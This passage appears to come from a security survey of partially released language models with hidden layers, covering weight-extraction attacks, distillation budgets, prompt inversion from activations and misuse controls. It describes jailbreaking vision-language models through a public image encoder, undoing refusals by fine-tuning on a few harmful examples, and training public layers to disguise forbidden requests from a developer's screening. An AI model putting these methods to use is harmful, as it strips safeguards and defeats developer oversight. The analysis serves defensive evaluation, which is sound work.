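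LoRO, Soter and ArrowCloak regularly change their secret numbers so that an adversary cannot learn them over time. Zhou and colleagues' attack, called Collapse, exploits this precaution, because each change gives the adversary another scrambled copy of the same weights.

The adversary first works out which columns in different copies come from the same secret column. Suppose each copy's mask comes from two vectors, and the adversary puts 32 columns from one copy beside 32 from another. If both sets come from the same 32 secret columns, the 64 vectors span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the secret columns and two for each mask. If the sets share 31 secret columns, they span 37. The adversary swaps columns until the dimension falls to 36, then extends the matching to the rest of the matrix.

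Next, the adversary separates out the masks. Two different groups of columns from the same pair of copies span spaces that share only the mask directions, so the adversary can find those directions by intersecting the spaces. With two pairs of copies, the adversary can calculate each column's mask and subtract it.

The adversary then has the secret weights, except for the few entries that S changed, but their order and multipliers are unknown. It now uses the public base model for the first time, matching the columns with the base model's by cosine, as in ArrowMatch. Where an entry differs unusually from the base model's, the adversary assumes that S changed it and substitutes the base model's value. Finally, it fine-tunes the replica on the secret model's answers, using less than 1% as many examples as the vendor trained on.

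The table shows the average accuracy of the replicas over ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights.

| Scheme | Exposed weights | Replica's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | W + S | 90.5% |
| LoRO | W + L | 90.6% |
| TSQP | W D | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | W Π | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | (W + L) D Π | 90.3% |
| all four operations | (W + S + L) D Π | 90.0% |
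| no protection | W | 91.1% |
| fully hidden | none | 62.5% |

Each result comes from a single run, but the differences between the schemes are much smaller than the gap between them and the fully hidden model. But the fully hidden baseline is probably too low. The adversary in that baseline fine-tuned BERT-base on roughly 670 labelled film reviews and got only 58.2% right, whereas Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied a similar model well with 1,536 queries.

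Single-use masks protect activations, but a mask built from a few vectors leaves most directions of the weights uncovered, and each new copy exposes the same weights again. LoRO and ArrowCloak were designed on the mistaken assumption that changing the secret numbers would limit what the adversary could learn.

### Two new constructs and an untested adversary

Zhou and colleagues propose two operations that the old formula does not cover. The first replaces each column with a mixture of two secret columns, so no exposed column corresponds to a single column of the base model. The second also mixes the rows, and the protected hardware applies the inverse mixing to the layer's input so that the output stays correct. Both take little compute because each mixture combines only two columns or rows. In a prototype, one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, compared with 923 under ArrowCloak.

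Under this defence, the replicas averaged 62.2% accuracy over nine combinations of model and task, or 1.00 times the fully hidden baseline. The ratio ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 in individual cases. A ratio below 1 means that using the exposed weights made the replica worse, so a real adversary would ignore them. Counting those cases as 1.00 raises the average ratio to about 1.06.

More seriously, the tests used Collapse without adapting it to the new operations. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that the defence is secure in general. By Kerckhoffs's principle, the adversary would know about the mixing and design an attack for it.

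If an exposed column were the sum of two unrelated secret columns of equal length, its cosine with each would still be about 0.71, so an adversary could look for the pair of base columns whose sum best matches it. Mixing the rows makes this harder because it also changes the numbers within each column. Zhou and colleagues leave attacks that try to undo both operations to future work.

GroupCover, an earlier scheme, also mixes columns, but it groups them by how close they are to one another. Zhou and colleagues point out that the base model may therefore help the adversary guess the groups. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes existing schemes as either secure but slow or fast but insecure, and proposes another design.

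### Models with no public relative

All these attacks on fine-tuned models use a published model that is close to the secret one. Liu and colleagues tested an attack without such a model. Their target was a fine-tuned GPT-2, and their reference was a separately trained GPT-2 with the same architecture but different random starting weights.

The attack placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, about as many as guessing would, and the copy's accuracy on a two-choice task fell from 91.1% to 51.8%. Knowing the architecture is therefore no substitute for knowing the base model. Separately trained networks can learn similar abilities, but their columns have no common order or direction.

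An adversary who is unsure of the base model can use the same comparison to find it. For each exposed column, the adversary measures how much better the best match in a candidate model is than the second best. The average difference was 0.805 for the right GPT-2 and 0.009 for the separately trained one. The test used only two candidates, so it does not show how well this method would distinguish between close relatives of the secret model.

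A company that trains a model from scratch and publishes no version of it is therefore safe from ArrowMatch, but some steps of the later attacks still work. The adversary can find ArrowCloak's mask direction from the exposed weights alone. With several refreshed copies, it can also remove a LoRO-style mask and align the columns across copies. The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* needs no base model either, because it recovers the secret order by sending chosen vectors to the TEE.

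After removing the masks, the adversary would have the true columns in an unknown order and with unknown lengths. It might recover the order and lengths from the model's answers, or from how neighbouring layers fit together. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested this, so their near-perfect copies are weak evidence of how well a model without a public relative would resist copying.

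Some models fall between these extremes because they began as public models but went through much more training. Liu and colleagues tested fairly light fine-tuning, with at most 6,315 steps, but matching may survive much larger changes. In a matrix of 768 random columns with 768 numbers each, a column's highest cosine with an unrelated column would be about 0.12. If training added a change three times as long as the original column and perpendicular to it, the new column's cosine with the original would still be 0.32. In real matrices, some columns resemble one another, so a vendor would have to measure how closely its own weights still match the base model.

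That measurement can also go out of date, because an adversary can store the obfuscated weights and wait. If the vendor later publishes an earlier version of the model, or somebody leaks one, the adversary will have the reference it needs to match the columns.

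## How many queries, how much data and how much computing the adversary has

A defence that works against 500 queries may fail against 5,000. In Huang and colleagues' tests, raising the number of attack texts from 51,000 to 500,000 barely helped the attacker against SOLID but clearly helped when only the last layer was secret. A vendor who had tested only the smaller number could not have predicted this. A security claim therefore has to specify how many queries the adversary sends, and how much other data and computing it has.

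Queries, data and computing can partly replace one another. An adversary with few queries can train on text from the web, and one with more computing can try more ways of fitting the same query answers.

### An adversary who sends no queries

Anyone can download the public layers and experiment on them without contacting the vendor. The simplest experiment is to leave the hidden layers out. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to its input:

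x_{ℓ+1} = x_ℓ + f_ℓ(x_ℓ).

An adversary who doesn't know f_ℓ can pass x_ℓ straight to the next layer. If the hidden layer would have turned (10, 4) into (10.3, 3.9), skipping it causes an error of only 0.3 in one number and 0.1 in the other, though later layers may magnify these errors.

SOLID's distillation difficulty also tests an adversary who makes no queries, but it replaces the withheld layer with random weights, whose correction is unrelated to the original layer's. Skipping the layer is often a much better guess.

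Researchers who want smaller and faster models have studied skipping layers for years. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the first layer was crucial, but deleting any other single layer hardly affected the model's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without further training. In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Llama2-7B got worse only gradually on many benchmarks as the experimenters skipped more of its middle layers.

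The adversary can also compensate for the missing layers by briefly training the remaining ones on public text, which pruning researchers call healing. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers and healed the models with 164 million or 328 million tokens from C4, a public collection of web text. Each experiment ran on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Scores on the MMLU exam questions stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped to the level of guessing after the removal of 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen family.

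These results cast doubt on part of the case for SOLID. Huang and colleagues reported that hiding layer 14 of Llama2-7B protected the model about as well as hiding its first layer. But an adversary who skipped layer 14 would probably keep most of the model's abilities without sending a query. The adversary could then train a replacement layer, starting with output weights of zero, which has the same effect as skipping the layer, instead of starting from random weights.

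### Which positions an adversary can skip

The first layers are usually the hardest to do without. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) divided four recent models into groups of two layers and tested about 53,000 combinations of removed groups. It calls a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Llama-3.1-8B had three critical groups out of 16, Qwen3-14B had three out of 20, and Gemma-3-4B had five out of 17. The critical groups were usually the first ones. This supports SOLID's choice of the first layers, although the adversary may still be able to learn a replacement for a layer it cannot skip.

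Gromov and colleagues advise against ever removing the final layer, because it changes its input much more than the layers just before it do. An adversary who lacks the final layer would have to train a new one. The layers just before it are usually the easiest to remove, so a vendor who hides only those gains little protection.

The effect of removing a middle layer is less predictable. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that removing layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, cut its accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. The effect can also depend on the task. Removing layer 14 of the same model cut accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and about 1% on a programming one.

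Hinostroza and colleagues show that a vendor cannot reliably find important layers by measuring how much each one changes the direction of its input. They prove that a layer can change the direction by an arbitrarily small amount and still be essential, because later layers may amplify its effect. In OLMo, Mistral and Pythia, the measure was only weakly or moderately related to the loss of accuracy.

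They recommend removing the layer and testing the model directly, with a score that allows for guessing:

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − r) / (accuracy with it − r),

where r is the accuracy of guessing and the score counts any result below r as r. On two-choice questions, a fall from 80% to 65% gives a relevance of 0.5, since the model has lost half of its advantage over guessing. A vendor could use the same score to measure an adversary's replica, which would avoid crediting it for lucky answers as the distillation ratio does.

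How important a layer appears also depends on the benchmark. In Su and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, some middle layers had little effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text. Yet models without those layers scored 24% to 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Removing a quarter of the layers from deeper in the models left scores of 67.1% and 68.4%.

### What a few queries add

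Su and colleagues also tested a repair that needs no training but does need activations from the complete model. It replaces a block of missing layers with one matrix T, fitted by least squares to reproduce the block's output vectors. The matrix acts on part of the output of the last layer before the gap, so the repair cannot work if the first layer is missing.

An adversary who sends no queries lacks the hidden layers' output vectors. But when those layers are in the middle of the model, the customer's machine receives the vectors during normal use. Su and colleagues fitted their matrices on 128 passages of 256 tokens each, or 32,768 tokens in total. An adversary could collect that much data with 128 short queries.

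In Qwen3-1.7B, the linear repair made perplexity much lower after layers were removed. The complete model had a perplexity of 26.5. Removing ten consecutive layers out of 28 raised it to about 228 for the least damaging choice of block. With the repair, the lowest perplexity was 54.3, possibly for a different block. A vendor would hide a more important block than these, but a vendor who tested only against an adversary without queries could still greatly overestimate the protection against one who sends 128 queries.

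The repair also affects whether a vendor should hide neighbouring layers or scattered ones. Without it, removing several neighbouring layers does more damage than the sum of their individual effects. When Su and colleagues removed at least four groups, the best single block gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher than the best scattered choice. With the repair, a single block was usually close to the best choice, because one matrix can correct for all its layers together. A vendor who hides one large middle block is therefore relying on extra damage that an adversary can largely undo with a small number of recorded activations.

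Answers from the complete model help even when the adversary sees no activations. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and fine-tuned the rest on about 50,000 public instructions. They trained one version on the public answers, which an adversary could do without queries, and another on the original model's answers to the same instructions. The second version kept 91.4% of the original's performance on multiple-choice tests, 25.9 percentage points more than the first.

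Mathematics and programming were harder to recover. With a different instruction set, using the original model's answers added 31.2 points on generation tasks, but the repaired Llama model still kept only 63.4% of its performance. Shrestha and colleagues then trained all the remaining weights on the original models' answers to the training questions from the GSM8K mathematics test.

| Model with a quarter of its layers removed | GSM8K before repair | Best score after repair | Complete model |
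|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |
| Mistral-7B | not reported in the text | 11.3% | 46.1% |

Much more training did not close the gap in Minitron, a published model made by removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers. Its developers trained it on about 94 billion tokens with the original model as teacher, and after further fine-tuning by Shrestha and colleagues it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. The developers reported better results after additional training on mathematics and code, so 23.9% is not the limit of what repair can achieve.

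Pruning experiments can understate the threat because they aim to produce a shorter model, whereas an adversary can replace the missing layers with new ones of the same size. They can also overstate it, because researchers usually remove the layers that matter least and a vendor can hide the ones that matter most. A vendor can use the same methods to test its plan directly, by deleting the layers it intends to hide, fine-tuning the rest on public text and measuring the model's performance.

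### How much information the hidden weights contain

The following count is an illustration of how much data an adversary would need to recover a layer exactly. One layer of Llama2-7B has about 202 million weights. If the adversary sees the vector that leaves the layer, each token supplies 4,096 numbers, so

202 million / 4,096 ≈ 49,400 tokens

supply as many numbers as there are weights. This is about the length of a short novel.

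An adversary who sees only the chosen word learns much less. One choice among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens conveys at most about 15 bits. The layer's weights take up 16 bits each, so exact recovery of arbitrary weights needs at least

202 million × 16 / 15 ≈ 216 million tokens.

The true requirement would be higher, because the adversary can often guess the next word and then learns little from seeing it. The adversary would need less for an approximate copy, or for exact recovery if it already had a similar public layer.

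Collecting as many output numbers as there are weights does not guarantee that the adversary can solve for the weights. Some of the numbers may repeat information the adversary already has, and the equations are nonlinear, which can make them extremely hard to solve. Shi and Fu attacked feed-forward blocks of Qwen3-0.6B, which have about 9.4 million weights each. Matching the number of weights in one block would take about 9,200 queries, but their complete procedure took about 28 million. Equation-solving attacks on a single linear layer, by contrast, need hardly more queries than it takes to match the number of weights.

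Even one token from each of the 51,000 texts in SOLID's standard attack would have given the adversary more than 49,400 vectors. The adversary therefore had enough information, and SOLID's resistance at this budget depends on the difficulty of finding the right weights. A better search method could defeat the defence with the same data. If the adversary had seen only words, the same texts, with at most 26 million tokens, would have been too few for any method to recover one arbitrary layer exactly.

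### Budgets in known distillation campaigns

Companies that want to copy a model can send far more queries than most experiments allow. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

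Anthropic based its attribution on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time it published. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic itself describes distillation as common and legitimate when developers use it on their own models. Anthropic also used the case to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

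Other American developers made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions.

If Anthropic's figures are right, even the smallest campaign collected about three times as many answers as SOLID's standard attack used. The largest collected 26 times as many as Huang and colleagues used in their 500,000-text test. If the answers averaged only 14 tokens each, the three campaigns together would have collected more than the 216 million tokens in the illustration above.

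The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At that rate, an adversary could carry out SOLID's standard attack with 77 accounts and the 500,000-text version with about 750. One proxy network, a service that resells access, controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaign's requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A limit on each account restricts the adversary only if the vendor also prevents it from opening many accounts.

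Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one prompt aimed at the same ability. This method can miss an adversary who spreads queries over ordinary-looking topics, and the queries that work best against a hidden layer may not look unusual. It also requires the vendor to see the traffic, and the vendor may see none of it when the hidden layers run in a trusted execution environment on the customer's machine.

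The vendor could put a query counter inside the TEE, but a limit that allows normal business use may also allow an attack. A machine that handles ten queries a second would reach 500,000 in about 14 hours. An adversary who needed more could buy several machines or combine the records of several customers.

### Matching budgets to adversaries

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defines five categories of attacker in a study of how to protect model weights. The categories, OC1 to OC5, describe an operation's people, time, money and existing access, and each includes everything the ones below it can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives the budgets for OC1 and OC3, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the definition of OC2. The last column of the table below adds examples of what the money could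 buy.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Example at this budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one amateur, several days | up to $1,000 | copying a film-review classifier through its answers, for $62 |
| OC2 | one person with broad security skills, several weeks | up to $10,000 | recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo in early 2024, for an estimated $8,000 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months | up to $1 million | 16 million exchanges, for $320,000 if each costs two cents |
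| OC5 | 1,000 leading experts, several years | up to $1 billion | training a model like GPT-4, for a reported $78 million |

Even the weakest attackers could heal a model on one graphics processor. If the processor rents for $2 an hour, $1,000 pays for about three weeks.

The categories help a vendor say which adversaries a claim covers. Testing a claim with a few hundred queries may show that it holds against a curious amateur, but is little evidence that it holds against a rival company. An adversary's budget is only a rough guide to who the adversary is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places nation-states in a tier that starts at $10 million, but the same tier includes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995. Its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 prices.

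RAND lists model extraction and distillation among 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, alongside burglary, bribery and ordinary hacking. The experts it consulted agreed that it was highly uncertain how feasible AI-specific attacks are. A well-funded adversary will use the cheapest route, so raising the cost of extraction to $10 million does little to protect the model if an employee would copy the hidden layers for $100,000.

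RAND also warns against judging state attackers by the full cost of developing an attack, because they can reuse their tools. The same applies to partial release. Once somebody has written a program that recovers the hidden layers of one product, attacking another with the same architecture may require only the queries and the computing.

### Released layers cannot be recalled

A vendor can shut down a server or stop accepting queries, but it cannot take back layers that people have downloaded. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, which copies files directly between users' computers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that BitTorrent's design prevents any one party from controlling it. RAND says that securing particular copies of a fully released model has no value.

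The public layers have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, run on cheaper computers than today's. If the price of computing halves every two years, an attack that costs $1 million in computing today will cost less than $8,000 in 14 years. That would move it from OC3's budget to OC2's even if the method did not improve. Methods can improve much faster than that. The ArrowCloak scheme was broken by another group within about a year.

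An adversary that loses query access cannot collect more answers, but it keeps the ones it has. If those answers determine the hidden weights, the adversary can wait for a better search method. This is the danger when boundary activations are visible, because tens of thousands of tokens may be enough to determine the weights. If many different weights fit the answers, the adversary cannot use more computing to tell which are right, although it may still find a replica that works well enough.

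For cutting off access to be useful, a vendor has to do it early and count the queries of all customers together. This is easiest when the hidden layers run on the vendor's own server. If they run in a TEE on the customer's machine, the vendor can make the TEE stop working unless its licence is renewed. But the customer still has the encrypted layers, and an adversary who later breaks the TEE can read them directly, however few queries it has sent.

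## What the adversary wants: copies, training data, users' inputs or changed behaviour

An adversary who cannot copy the hidden layers may still want to learn about the training data, read what other people type into the model, trick the model into wrong answers, or make it do things its developer forbids. These goals require different information than copying does, so a layout that prevents copying may not prevent them.

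Huang and colleagues ran three attacks of this kind on Llama2-7B, using only the model's answers. SOLID hid about 3% of the model, while SAP-DP hid 81% and added noise to the scores. The reference column shows what they call the gold standard, which for crafted prompts is LED, a defence built to resist such prompts.

| Attack | Measure | SOLID | SAP-DP | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | AUC | 72.3 | 72.2 | 58.0 |
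| Attribute inference | accuracy within three guesses | 85.0% | 83.9% | 43.9% |
| Crafted prompts | success rate | 26.5% | 24.9% | 0% |

The AUC is the percentage chance that the attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it, so guessing scores 50. SAP-DP hides about 26 times as much as SOLID but protects hardly any better. Huang and colleagues say SOLID's results are weak because it leaves the model's answers unchanged, and they list membership inference among the attacks it does not address.

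The experiments did not include a fully hidden model. But a fully hidden model that gave the same answers would be just as vulnerable to these three attacks, because they use only the model's answers.

### Training data

The membership inference result probably understates the risk, because SOLID's adversary holds most of the weights and can read the boundary activations as well as the answers. Mo and colleagues attacked DarkneTZ using the activations and gradients of its visible layers, and an adversary could try the same on SOLID's public layers.

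A developer who wants to prevent both copying and membership inference gets conflicting advice, because DarkneTZ hides the last layers to protect the training data, while SOLID publishes those layers.

The attribute inference result is weaker evidence about training data. Huang and colleagues followed a method by Staab and colleagues (2023), in which a language model reads comments and guesses the author's personal details, such as age or location. A high score mainly shows that the model is good at guessing from the text it is given.

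Customers' records also need protection. When a hospital fine-tunes the public layers on patient files, the changed weights are outside the protected hardware and may reveal something about those files. A thief who copied the weights could run them with the hidden part of another customer's product to test whether a particular patient's file was in the training data.

### Reading users' inputs from activations

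When the adversary wants users' inputs, the victim is the user, and the developer may be the adversary. Suppose a hospital runs the first layers on its own computers and sends the boundary activations to the developer's server, as in SAP. The text stays in the hospital, but the developer, a company that hosts the server, or anyone who intercepts the traffic can try to reconstruct it from the activations. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar risk when several users each host some of a model's layers.

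An observer who intercepts activations and has the layers that produced them can check guesses about the input text. The observer runs each guess through those layers and compares the result with the intercepted activations. If the layers are public, anyone who intercepts the activations can do this.

The method works only if different texts produce different activations. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that they almost always do in transformers that process text from left to right. The proof takes any two different texts and measures the squared distance between the vectors that the model computes for their last tokens. This distance varies so smoothly with the weights that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights for which the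 distance is not zero. It then shows that training almost never moves randomly chosen starting weights into the set of measure zero.

The proof assumes smooth activation functions and doesn't establish how far apart the vectors are, so Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They would have counted vectors less than a millionth apart as identical.

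Their attack, SIPIT, recovers a text one token at a time. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the adversary can proceed as follows:

1. It tries possible first tokens until one reproduces the first observed vector.
2. It keeps that token and tries possible second tokens in the same way.
3. It continues to the end of the text.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a 20-token text takes at most about a million checks, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of that length. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. It also recovered every 10-token prompt tested on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with their weights rounded to four bits, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

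SIPIT needs the vector at every position. The last vector alone identifies the text in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work the problem of recovering the text from it efficiently. SIPIT still succeeds with noisy vectors if the noise is less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' vectors. For example, if the two closest candidates produce vectors 0.6 apart, noise of length 0.2 leaves the observed vector nearer to the right one.

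Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a slower method, which adjusts a made-up token vector until the model's output matches, then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's last layer, and 97.5% when they doubled the number of adjustment steps and checked up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most mistakes involved common function words.

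SIPIT was right on all 100 prompts in a shared set and ran about 47 times faster than the more accurate version. But when the slower method chooses a wrong token, the mismatch with the observed vectors reliably jumps by many orders of magnitude, so the adversary can tell which reconstructions to trust without seeing the original text.

### Recovery from deeper layers

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations from deep in a model are too abstract to reveal the input text, using models with up to 70 billion weights (*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*). Their attack also adjusts input vectors until the model reproduces the observed activations, then picks the nearest real tokens. For deeper layers, where adjusting the vectors directly became unstable, it builds each one from a fixed set of basis vectors.

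The table shows results for 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. The F1 score combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. For layer 8, the table gives the method with more exact matches.

| Activations after layer | F1 score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
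| 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Prompts get harder to recover at deeper layers, but not steadily. An older attack that used only the model's written answers had a higher F1 score (75.9) than the new attack on the middle layer, but it recovered only 16.2% of the prompts exactly, about half the new attack's rate. It also failed on a 384-token prompt that the new attack recovered almost completely.

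With better settings, Dong and colleagues recovered long medical prompts from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B with average F1 scores of 96.7 and 97.9 on two datasets. They recovered a 4,112-token prompt with an F1 score of 86.9. Their attack also worked on Llama-3.3-70B, but it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory as on the smaller model.

### When the observer lacks the first layers

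Both SIPIT and the main attack by Dong and colleagues need the weights of every layer before the point where the observer reads the activations. An outside observer lacks those weights if the first layers are hidden, as in SOLID. Dong and colleagues tried using a related public model instead, but it worked poorly. When they trained Llama-3-8B to imitate a medical model derived from it, the best average F1 score was 43.4.

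An attack that translates activations back into text did much better. To train the translator, the adversary sends its own texts to the model and records the activations they produce. The adversary needs access to the hidden layers but not their weights. Against Llama-3.1-8B, this attack scored 96.9 on short prompts similar to its training data and 65.8 on a different set. Against Llama-3.3-70B, a translator trained on about 9,500 texts scored 90.8 on mental-health prompts and 60.4 on programming prompts. Hiding the first layers therefore protects users best when their inputs are unlike anything the adversary can collect.

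An adversary who buys the same product may not need a translator. It could run each guess through its own copy of the hidden layers and compare the activations, which is all the basic version of SIPIT requires. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, trying guesses in random order would take about 16,000 guesses per token on average. The developer could prevent this by giving each customer's product different hidden weights, or by masking the activations with fresh random numbers.

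Weaker disguises protect users' text less reliably. Huang, Hong and Wei (2026), in *DeepInvert*, attacked systems that shuffle the vocabulary, mix token vectors or add noise before sending anything to the server. Their attack learns from texts the adversary has disguised itself and from intercepted vectors whose original text it doesn't know. Against a scheme called ObfusLM, it recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. Some noise-based defences protected the text while keeping the model useful, but only for simple tasks such as classifying whole sentences. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, instead train the representation to reveal less about the prompt, and report up to 35% less attack success than with existing defences.

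Activations can leak even if the device running the model never transmits them. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to the processor of a Raspberry Pi computer while it ran Llama-3.2-1B. They estimated the model's last hidden vector from the electromagnetic signal and multiplied it by the public vocabulary matrix to find the word that the model was generating. On 50 sensitive words they had recorded beforehand, they were right 94.3% of the time. For other words, the right token was among their top 100 candidates, out of about 128,000 tokens, in 67% of cases. They also used the estimated vectors to recover the general meaning of users' prompts. A published last layer helps such an adversary, who can use it to convert a leaked vector directly into words.

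### Misleading the model through a public encoder

An adversary may want the model to give the wrong output for a particular input. For example, it might want a face-recognition system to identify one person as another. If the hidden part receives the input only through a public encoder, the adversary can design the attack using the encoder alone.

Suppose the encoder turns three numbers (x₁, x₂, x₃) into two, (x₁ + x₂, x₃). The inputs (5, 1, 2) and (1, 5, 2) both become (6, 2), so any hidden part gives the same answer for both. The adversary can work this out without knowing anything about the hidden weights.

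In practice, an adversary usually achieves only a close match. If the hidden part is a linear classifier, an error of length δ in the embedding changes the difference between two answers' scores by at most wδ, where w is the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The answer stays the same if wδ is smaller than the top answer's lead over each rival.

Bolun Wang and colleagues described this attack in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018). They slightly changed a picture until its internal features in a public network resembled those of a different picture, which misled private classifiers built on the network. In *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019), Rezaei and Liu showed that the adversary doesn't need a target picture. The adversary can search for inputs that strongly activate one of the public network's features, since a classifier often relies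 on such a feature for one of its answers.

When Fu and colleagues used such matches to identify hidden encoders, 26 of 50 images worked against one service, but only 1 worked against another. They built those images from random noise, but an adversary who must keep the original picture recognisable has less freedom to change it.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also connect a public image encoder to a language model. *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) describes an attack on two such models that used only the image encoder's weights. The attack paired harmless-looking text with images whose embeddings resembled those of harmful content, and the models produced answers that their safeguards should have blocked.

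The same attack can work on a fully hidden model if the adversary guesses which public encoder it uses. Partial release removes the need to guess, and publishing a fine-tuned encoder gives the adversary exact weights it could not otherwise download. Gecko might be harder to attack this way because its hidden part receives features from about 50 places in the network, many of which the adversary would have to match at once. If the first layers are hidden, the adversary cannot calculate how to adjust the input, but it can still try many inputs and observe how the boundary activations change.

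### Changing behaviour by fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. Hiding some layers does not preserve this training, because customers can retrain the others.

Huang and colleagues' results show how much customers can change a model released under SOLID. After fine-tuning on legal questions, Llama2-7B scored 90.8% under SOLID, compared with 51.8% for a model that customers could not change. On financial questions, the scores were 82.0% and 38.7%. A fully public version scored 90.5% on the legal questions and 84.1% on the financial ones. SOLID is meant to let customers adapt the model, but they could also use this freedom to train it to stop refusing requests.

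No published study appears to have measured how well safeguards survive fine-tuning in a partly hidden model. Huang and colleagues' alignment test measured the general quality of the model's answers, and their test with crafted prompts used a model that no customer had altered. That test also counted keywords in the answers, which is a crude measure of whether the model gave harmful help.

Evidence from fully hidden models suggests that the safeguards would be easy to remove. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to undo its safeguards. The researchers did this through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20, without holding any of the weights. A customer who fine-tunes public layers on their own hardware has more freedom, because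 the developer cannot see or reject the training examples.

Hiding layers could still make the safeguards harder to remove if refusals depended mainly on the hidden layers and retraining the public ones could not compensate. A developer could test this by fine-tuning the public layers on harmful examples and comparing the result with a fully public model given the same training. SOLID chooses which layers to hide to prevent copying, and there is no reason to expect the same choice to protect refusals.

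### Refusing to run the hidden part

If the hidden layers run on the developer's server, a customer who has removed the safeguards by altering the public layers still needs the server for every answer. The developer can therefore disable the altered model by closing the customer's account, which would not work if it had published every layer. This control depends on protection against copying, because a customer with a good replica of the hidden layers no longer needs the server.

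The developer also has to notice the misuse. A server that runs the first layers receives the prompt and can screen it, but if it runs the last layers, it receives activations, and the developer would have to examine those or the answers. Reconstructing the prompt from activations would help the developer detect misuse, but it would also expose text that the customer meant to keep private. Under Gecko, the server receives only encrypted features and could not screen them.

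Screening can also fail because the customer controls the public layers. A customer could train them to treat harmless-looking phrases as code for forbidden requests. If the last layers are public, the customer could also train them to produce answers that never reach the server. The developer might still stop serving that customer based on other evidence, such as a police report.

A TEE on the customer's machine weakens this control because the developer no longer handles each request. The developer may never learn of the misuse. If it does, it can refuse to renew the licence, but the hidden part keeps working until the current licence expires. The developer could put an automatic filter inside the TEE, but the filter would take up scarce protected memory, and customers could try to defeat it in private, with as many attempts as the TEE allows.

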